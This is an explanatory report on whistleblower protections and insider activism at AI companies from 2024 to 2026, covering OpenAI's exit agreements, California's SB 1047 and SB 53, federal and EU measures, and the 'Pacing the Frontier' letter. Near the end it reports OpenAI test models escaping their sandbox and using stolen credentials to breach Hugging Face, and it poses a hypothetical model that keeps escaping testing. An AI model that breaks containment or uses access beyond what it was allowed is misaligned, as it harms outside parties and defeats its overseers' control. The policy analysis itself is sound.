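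Altman responded on X on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had been unaware of the provision, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. On 22 May, Vox published leaked company documents that made his claim of ignorance harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity. Altman and several colleagues answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

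In a memo to former employees on 23 May, seen by CNBC, OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested shares, whether or not the owner had signed an exit agreement. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and would not enforce existing ones unless they were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the departing person. Kokotajlo could therefore keep the shares he had been prepared to lose.

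Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of former staff. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, doubted this because few people had publicly confirmed that they were free. Their silence is weak evidence, since most people told of their release have no reason to announce it. Some former employees did criticise OpenAI openly afterwards. Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* reported that they had warned the state's attorney general that the company's for-profit plans threatened its non-profit mission.

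### Why OpenAI gave way in six days

OpenAI could meet this demand at little cost. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, so dropping the threat to do so cost it no money. A competitor also could not win customers by keeping such a clause. Google had likewise given up forced arbitration at little cost after the 2018 walkout.

The clause also affected nearly everyone at OpenAI, including people with no strong views about AI risk, because every employee with shares would face the same choice when they left. The executives had good reason to take the staff's anger seriously. In November the staff had threatened to resign together, partly to protect the value of their shares, and now they had learned that management could use those shares against them.

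Other problems made OpenAI's position worse. It had withdrawn one of ChatGPT's voices after the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that it resembled hers. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, had resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune (2024) listed reports that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. These accusations of neglecting safety made it hard for OpenAI to defend a contract that stopped its former safety researchers from discussing the subject.

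The leaked documents probably prompted OpenAI's general release of former employees. Altman had responded to the first Vox report by apologizing and denying that he knew about the exit terms, but the documents contradicted his denial, and the release followed the next day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had been working on a fix as quickly as possible, so it might have changed the paperwork for future leavers anyway. It seems much less likely that it would have written to hundreds of former employees that week without the leak.

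Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, credit the media coverage with making the company back down. But the coverage depended on insiders. Some leaked the documents, and Kokotajlo's willingness to give up a fortune to stay free to speak made the story far more vivid than the contract alone could have.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

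On 4 June, less than two weeks after the release, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) sought similar protection for staff at other companies and against other forms of punishment. Of the 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous, including all four current employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

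The signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could provide enough oversight. They gave no example, but OpenAI's board had been the best-known such structure until the company's staff forced it out. They argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

They also identified a gap in the law, because ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal activity and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. The lawyer Stephen Kohn thought the gap was narrower. He told Whistleblower Network News that about 45 states, including California, have public policy exceptions that can protect reports to the authorities even when nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues are less optimistic and describe state law as a patchwork that mostly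 protects reports of legal violations. Neither view gives employees reason to expect protection if they talk to a newspaper.

The signatories did not describe any particular dangerous model or failed test, partly because of the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about. This made their letter easier for companies to ignore than Haugen's files. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the episode as part of a familiar pattern in which executives lose interest in a safety team, some of its members protest publicly, and the company dissolves the team and declares its work everyone's responsibility.

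OpenAI answered that staff could already raise concerns at leadership office hours and at regular question sessions with the board, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. It could also have mentioned its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, before the letter, so the letter can't have prompted it.

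### What the companies adopted

The signatories wanted companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, and to stop punishing it by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI had largely agreed to this in May, before the letter existed. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety requirements for its more capable models, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to prevent people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind made no comparable public promise in response to the letter.

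They also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. OpenAI has provided part of this. The policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January lets staff report anonymously through the Integrity Line, and the company says it cannot see data that would identify them. Staff may also report to a government agency without telling the company first. But Integrity Line reports go to OpenAI's compliance team, which decides whether to pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy provides no independent organisation to receive reports, and it covers former employees only where European Union law requires it.

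The request for a culture of open criticism included a right to raise concerns with the public as long as trade secrets stayed protected. OpenAI's policy encourages internal disagreement and allows reports to the authorities, but it does not promise staff that right, and it lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct.

OpenAI has not accepted the letter's most ambitious request, that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. It still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason. An appendix for staff in the European Union, who have somewhat more protection, explains that the law may protect public disclosure if nobody acted on an earlier report or if there is an imminent danger to the public. That resembles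 the letter's request, although EU protection is still tied to breaches of EU law.

OpenAI has narrowed the gap between how it handles internal reports of illegal acts and reports of lawful dangers. The three-page policy that OpenAI (2024) published that October covered AI safety only where someone had broken a law or a company rule. Staff who disagreed with a lawful product launch had to raise it with the team responsible. The 2026 version lets staff report any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm people, and it forbids retaliation against those who do. However, it does not treat the review of a safety concern as a formal investigation. The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two working days and give an update within 30, but it sets no such targets for safety concerns.

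AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies and found that it at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also warned that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require, and that staff who disagree with the outcome cannot appeal. AIWI had an interest in finding progress, because it was campaigning for such policies and had discussed its recommendations with OpenAI. Its criticisms, however, are specific and easy to check against the policy's text.

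At the time of that assessment, Google DeepMind had published no whistleblowing policy, even though two of the letter's signatories had worked there. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said its policy was not public. By January 2026 it had published a policy that lets employees report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not concerns that the Responsible Scaling Policy itself is too weak.

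It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to any of this. OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy four months after the letter, but Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* connects publication with the revelations about the exit agreements, which had damaged the company much more than the letter had. California's new AI safety law is a stronger alternative explanation for the 2026 revision. The law had just taken effect, and OpenAI's policy names it and directs staff to the state attorney general's hotline.

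### The securities complaint and the letters from Congress

By July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers had sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a seven-page complaint, which the Washington Post obtained. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements could have exposed workers to penalties for reporting concerns to federal regulators. They also said the agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards, and that both restrictions broke federal law.

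This was a clever way around the gap that the June letter had described. No federal law prohibited releasing an unsafe AI model, but obstructing reports to the commission was already illegal, so the whistleblowers could complain about the contracts without proving anything about the technology. The commission is not known to have penalised OpenAI. The policy published that October states that staff may report to the commission and give it documents. That fits the complaint, but many companies include similar wording, so it is weak evidence that the complaint had an effect.

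Five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman later in July with questions about safety and about OpenAI's treatment of employees who raised concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote in early August about the agreements. OpenAI responded to the growing criticism with a thread on X about its safety work, according to *OpenAI Shares Safety Updates Following Whistleblower Complaints*. It also confirmed to the senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement clauses unless they were mutual. OpenAI had promised former staff the same in May, but it would risk more embarrassment by breaking a written assurance to senators.

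Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also sent Altman a letter. In its footnotes they cited the New York Times article in which the June signatories had explained their fears. The signatories had therefore drawn attention in Congress within weeks, but no legislation. In May 2025 Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which Congress had not passed when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

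### The prediction that the letter would fail

The day after the June letter appeared, Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) predicted that it would probably be as "ineffectual" as the letter of March 2023. Prominent researchers and executives had asked in that earlier letter for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, but no pause followed. The article argued that companies had already committed tens of billions of dollars and that, once in a race, they always seemed to move faster than the people urging caution. It noted that the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 "did get results", but that letter had asked for the return of a chief executive who favoured rapid growth.

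Axios was right about the race, since nothing suggests that the 13 signatories slowed any company down. Nor did they stop safety researchers from leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained by August 2024. He thought people were "individually giving up". Each departure left fewer people inside the company who knew enough to object.

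But the prediction concerned something the letter's signatories had not requested. They wanted protection for people who speak about risks, and the companies could grant most of that without delaying any products. That request has been partly met. OpenAI now has a channel for reporting dangers that break no law, and Anthropic has a narrower one, but neither has promised to tolerate the disclosure of confidential information to the public. The letter was one of several pressures behind these changes, and the exit agreement scandal was probably a stronger one.

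Axios also wrote in 2024 that technology companies had largely lost interest in the argument about AI's long-term dangers. Their interest had returned by September 2026, when Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who no longer believed they could safely slow the race alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. The 2024 letter probably did not cause this change, since AI systems had become far more capable in the meantime.

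## Whistleblower law for AI workers, 2021 to 2026

In September 2025 California passed a law protecting some employees who report dangers that break no law, which partly closed a gap the "Right to Warn" letter had identified. AI company staff had helped make the case for this protection, but in the last weeks before the vote legislators gave in to opponents and removed contractors from the bill. Most employees remained protected only when reporting breaches of the law. An insider had much more influence over an earlier California law on a more ordinary kind of secrecy.

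### Ifeoma Ozoma and the Silenced No More Act

Ifeoma Ozoma worked on public policy at Pinterest. She and a colleague, Aerica Shimizu Banks, left in May 2020, and in June they publicly accused the company of race and sex discrimination and of retaliation. Both had signed non-disclosure agreements, so Pinterest could have sued them for speaking. A 2018 California law limited the use of such agreements to hide sexual harassment and sex discrimination, but it did not mention race, so it covered at most part of what they alleged.

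Ozoma worked with Connie Leyva, the state senator behind the 2018 law, on a bill to extend it. Ozoma helped draft the bill, and her consulting firm sponsored it with an association of employment lawyers and a women's rights group. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, the Silenced No More Act, in October 2021. Since January 2022, a settlement in California cannot stop someone from describing any kind of illegal workplace harassment or discrimination, although the amount paid can stay secret. A non-disparagement clause in an exit agreement must also state that the person remains free to discuss unlawful acts at work.

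Few insiders can claim as much credit for a statute as Ozoma. She had run into the gap in Leyva's law herself, and she helped write the text that closed it, though Leyva might have widened the law eventually anyway and the other sponsors had more experience in the state capital. Washington State passed a similar law in March 2022 after Chelsey Glasson, formerly of Google, and Cher Scarlett, formerly of Apple, campaigned for it.

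The Act did little for AI researchers worried about catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, wanted to be free to discuss dangers that didn't involve breaking the law.

### SB 1047 and the employees' letter

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its final version would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Employees could have told the state about a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm even if their company had broken no law.

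OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them and then cautiously favoured the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work. Hardly anyone attacked the whistleblower clauses. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them, even in their long letters to lawmakers.

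Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote in August that the company was using "scare tactics" against SB 1047. They pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it, although OpenAI claimed to be already doing most of what the bill required.

A larger group wrote to Newsom on 9 September, after both houses had passed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports around 120 signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113, of whom 37 still worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The signatories included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in May.

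The letter asked only for Newsom's signature, so its result is easy to judge. He vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) adds that he thought it too burdensome for the state's AI industry. The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom, counted 165 opponents on the industry side that he had also heard from.

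In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom did not object to the bill's whistleblower clauses. He appointed a group of experts to advise him on a better approach, and one of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised the bill. His choice of Li does not suggest that the letter had nearly persuaded him.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. The law took effect in January 2026 and relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The law keeps the whistleblower clauses in a narrower form.

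| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could report a lawful danger | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks | Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| Which dangers | An unreasonable risk of mass casualties, $500 million in damage or comparable harm | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind |
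| To whom | The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague on the risk side who has authority to deal with the problem |
| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees, and a rule of proof that favours the employee |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists three kinds of incident: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The list does not include a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, even if it could kill many people.

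All employees can still report that a company has broken the law, including SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, considers this the Act's main achievement. Before SB 53, a company could misdescribe its safety testing or ignore its own published framework without necessarily breaking any law. Either is now illegal for a large developer, so any of its employees can report the violation to the Attorney General.

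Nobody yet knows how many people can report dangers that break no law. LawAI points out that the group might include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can count as a critical safety incident. But a court might limit it to a few people on a safety team. The Act applies only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and in January 2026 LawAI could publicly identify only two, OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown since.

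The Act's clause on what employees may report refers to a danger, so a safety researcher can warn the Attorney General before anyone gets hurt. The San Francisco Public Press is therefore wrong to report that employees have no protection until harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees qualify and what companies must report. The newsroom also misreads a line that excludes falls in share prices from the damage counted towards the $1 billion threshold, taking it to stop whistleblowers from suing over lost share value.

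### Who shaped SB 53

Insiders plausibly contributed to whistleblower laws for AI workers, but this is hard to prove. Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, describes the protections as a response to concerns raised by employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary from Out of Control, traces the whistleblower clauses in so many AI bills to the labs' belief that their work could be catastrophic, which spread into employee culture and activism. Both accounts are what Collier calls "straw in the wind" evidence, which supports a hypothesis without confirming it.

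The match between the June 2024 letter and the clause on lawful dangers is better evidence of insiders' influence, but Wiener had introduced SB 1047 four months before the letter appeared. The San Francisco Public Press found that laws on aviation, cars, railways and Californian health care had for years protected reports of practices that may be legal, though Wiener called doing so a bold new step. Legislators could have borrowed the idea from any of those laws without hearing of Kokotajlo. Insiders probably made the protection seem urgent for AI, and Kokotajlo's exit agreement gave legislators a concrete example of why staff kept quiet.

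Newsom's experts did not originate the clauses either. Bloomberg Law reported on 25 March 2025 that a Senate panel had approved SB 53 with whistleblower protections already in it, and the experts' final report came out in June. A California Legislature analysis does credit their report for another part of the bill, a new requirement that developers disclose when a model passes a dangerous level of capability. The report also made the bill easier for Newsom to sign, since he had asked for the experts' advice and could say he was following it. In a California State Senate release, Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law and put competitors on an equal footing.

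The legislative record gives unusually direct evidence of the companies' influence on the bill. In July the bill still protected contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Between 2 and 5 September legislators replaced dozens of lines. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists several changes made "to address opposition concerns", including the removal of contractors, a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and the end of mandatory audits.

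It is unclear who asked for the changes. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that Wiener's spokesman attributed them to talks among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall the details, and the Senate withheld his correspondence. His office confirmed discussions with the industry group TechNet and technical help from Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill.

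The limit to safety staff is slightly harder to trace because the committee's list does not mention it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team about leaks of trade secrets and bad publicity. The wording came from Wiener's own SB 1047, which used almost the same phrase to define which contractors and advisers would qualify, while SB 53 applies it to employees.

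So SB 53 ended up without the protections for contractors and outside parties that the experts had recommended, even though Wiener had presented the bill as carrying out their report. A year earlier, David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, had warned a US Senate hearing that industry lobbyists would turn well-meant rules into "something that is meaningless" at the last moment. His warning overstates what happened to SB 53, but he was right about the timing.

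### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Saunders, Helen Toner (one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman) and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, testified at the same hearing in September 2024. Saunders told the senators about OpenAI's exit agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had already written to OpenAI about its contracts, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025.

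Grassley has championed whistleblower laws since the 1980s, but AI researchers gave him a specific problem to address. His bill would stop employers from using contracts to waive workers' rights under it, or from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Those provisions are well suited to the agreements that OpenAI staff had exposed.

According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security flaws that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to federal officials, members of Congress or a manager. Someone who suffered retaliation could win back the job, compensation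 and double the lost pay, but the bill offers no rewards for reporting.

The "substantial and specific" standard sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is familiar, because federal employees have worked under it for decades without courts requiring a catastrophe. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model would break out of a cybersecurity test and reach Hugging Face's systems, as happened in July 2026. It is unclear whether present law would have protected the employee for warning the government. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would be hard to foresee from a break-in at one software company.

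Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and in late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent. That bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. The defence bill was not final at the start of December, and chip exports were getting most of the attention, judging by *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that Congress leaves unfinished lapse in early January, when Democrats take over both chambers and Grassley loses his committee chairmanship.

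Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. By December, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules.

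### The EU's reporting channel

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online channel where insiders can anonymously report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can report in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are.

At first the channel offered secrecy but little legal protection. On 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 began to cover breaches of the AI Act. The directive forbids retaliation against employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders who report breaches, and against colleagues and relatives who help them. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason.

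AI insiders had little to do with this. Negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, before the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. When the Commission proposed the directive in 2018, it cited leaks about tax avoidance in Luxembourg and the Cambridge Analytica affair. Insiders in other industries therefore helped to win the protection that European AI workers now have.

### New York City's proposed reward

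An older New York State statute protects workers who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the conduct causing it is legal. LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough. The state's new AI safety law, the RAISE Act, relies on that statute instead of adding its own whistleblower clauses.

New York's city council wants to go further by paying people who report violations. Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, reported on 25 September 2026 that the plan was part of a package from the council's speaker, Julie Menin, which would also require outside testing and a shutdown switch. According to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, one bill would let anyone complain to the city's consumer protection department about a breach of its AI rules and receive 25% of any money the city recovered.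 A separate bill would protect employees and some contractors who report a substantial and specific threat. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes the payments as a pilot and the first scheme of its kind in the country.

The bill on testing and shutdown switches has a maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation. A quarter of that is $6,250, a tiny fraction of what Kokotajlo was prepared to give up. A company with thousands of violations could owe much more, but an engineer would have to guess the total before deciding whether to risk a career. Studies of other industries give a better idea of whether rewards work at all.

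The council heard the bills on 5 October, and there is no sign that it has passed them since.

### A dangerous model that breaks no law

Suppose a researcher on the safety team of a San Francisco AI company tests a model before its release. The model keeps escaping from its test environment, and she believes it could one day disable a hospital network and kill about 20 people. Her managers read her findings and decide to release the model anyway. Neither the law nor the company's published safety framework forbids the release.

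California's general whistleblower law and the Silenced No More Act do not help her, because she has no violation to report. SB 53 covers escape from a developer's control, but 20 deaths are too few to qualify unless serious injuries bring the total above 50. If she had good reason to expect 60 deaths, she could tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or her manager, and the company could not lawfully punish her. A contractor who ran the same tests would not have this protection, and neither would an engineer in the company's advertising business who happened to see the results.

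If the company's framework had promised not to release a model that escaped in testing, the release would break SB 53, and any employee could report it. How much employees can report therefore depends partly on how specific the company's promises are, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep them vague.

Under the federal bill, an employee or contractor could report that the company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, without having to estimate how many people might die. State law would probably already protect an employee in New York, though she would normally have to raise the matter with her employer first.

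A dangerous release is more likely to break the law in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If she believed the company had failed to do this, she would be reporting a suspected breach, and the directive would protect her as long as she had reasonable grounds for her belief, even if it turned out to be wrong. She could also use the AI Office's channel from San Francisco, but the directive would be of little use to her in a Californian employment dispute.

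If she worked in New York City, the council's protection bill would cover her warning, but she would get no reward because the city would have no penalty to share. None of the American measures would protect her if she gave her findings to a newspaper.

### Objections and use so far

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Gandhi, who sympathised with the companies, feared that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly and drag companies into disputes "in public or in private". SB 53 does much to address the worry about public disputes. Reports go to officials or managers and are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must weigh the risk to trade secrets before passing one on. These safeguards would work equally well for a contractor's report, so secrecy is a weak argument for denying contractors protection.

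The fear of frivolous claims is more reasonable, because AI risks are speculative and a disgruntled employee can always describe a disaster. But an employee needs reasonable cause for the belief, and airlines and railways operate under laws that protect any employee or contractor who reports a hazard. Some critics have the opposite concern, that the threshold for protection is too hard to meet. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. She exaggerates, because the Act requires reasonable belief, not proof. But LawAI also expects the threshold to deter people from reporting, since nobody can calculate whether a new kind of failure would kill 40 people or 60.

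SB 53's remedies are also weak. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law provides neither compensatory nor punitive damages, but LawAI thinks an employee who sued could recover damages. The rules of proof favour the employee, who only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

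SB 53 protects reports of danger even when the company has broken no law, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can act on those reports. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risk.

No report through California's hotline or the AI Office's channel has become public, and none is known to have led to a penalty. Both channels are confidential, so people may well have used them without the public knowing. From January 2027, the California Attorney General's office must publish anonymised information each year about the reports it has reviewed, which should give the first indication of whether companies had reason to fear a large number of claims.

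## The 2026 letter asking Washington for the means to slow AI

Whistleblower laws protect some people who report a dangerous AI model, but nobody has an established way to slow the whole industry in response. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop a way to do this, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter. By December the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks, but President Trump had publicly rejected anything that would control the technology.

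### The Hugging Face breach

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI admitted that its own AI agents had broken into another company's systems. It had been testing how well two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, could attack computer systems, and both were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said the models were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion on its own days before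 OpenAI connected it with the test.

Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nolan reports widespread alarm inside the companies. Dawn Song, a Meta vice president who signed the letter, cited ExploitGym in her public comment as evidence that AI agents can already find and exploit flaws in real software.

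The idea behind the letter was older than the breach, however. Axios reported that Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The letter does not mention Hugging Face, and its main subject is AI that does AI research, a different danger from agents that escape a test. The breach probably persuaded more people to sign, but the letter would have been written without it.

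### What the letter asked for

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a few sentences long. It starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If AI systems could design their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each generation might arrive faster than the last, until people could no longer understand or control the results. The signatories wrote that the world might need to "buy time" for security and oversight, but had no way to slow all the leading developers together. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and policy tools for controlling how fast automated AI research advances.

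The signatories did not describe these tools. Nolan reports that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time. Some experts compare this to nuclear arms control, where countries accept limits partly because they can check on each other. But the letter is so general that a modest research programme might satisfy some signatories, while others would insist on a treaty.

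Two non-profits helped organise the letter: Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, which had also sponsored SB 53. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

### Who signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day and counted 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Outsiders can look up the named employees but have to trust the organisers about the others. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon claimed to have signed with a real name, which the organisers replaced with the pseudonym, so they evidently knew the identity of at least one person.

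The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and 1,386 on 10 November, when *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared it with three others. It gained 190 signatures in the first five days but only 62 in the next three months, although public alarm about AI grew in the autumn. The organisers may have stopped recruiting.

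Some signatories were unusually senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed after the first day. Recruiters, salespeople and a content producer also signed, so not every signature should be treated as expert testimony about recursive self-improvement.

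Andrew Trask, whose figures appear in a post by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees that each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

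The Google figure is the least reliable because the signatories came from all over the company, including its cloud business, while the headcount used to calculate it is far too small to cover all of Google. The signatories were about 0.1% of Google's roughly 190,000 employees. Meta had 62 signatories on the first day, out of a workforce in the tens of thousands.

Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening. Some had probably not seen the letter, so not signing didn't necessarily mean disagreeing with it. But other causes have attracted more support from staff. At Google, more than 600 people signed the April letter against classified military work, three times as many as signed this one. At OpenAI, almost all the staff threatened to leave in 2023 over Altman's dismissal.

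### Why people who disagreed could sign

In 2025 a commenter on an online forum doubted that even 50 AI lab employees would sign a stronger statement. More than 1,000 people signed the 2026 letter, but it asked for less than such a statement would have, so it does not prove the commenter wrong.

The signatories wanted tools that governments could use later, and did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause". thezvi thinks the letter was skilfully drafted because it separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, used the word "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome could be. An employee who thought AI might kill everyone could therefore sign alongside a colleague mainly worried about cyberattacks.

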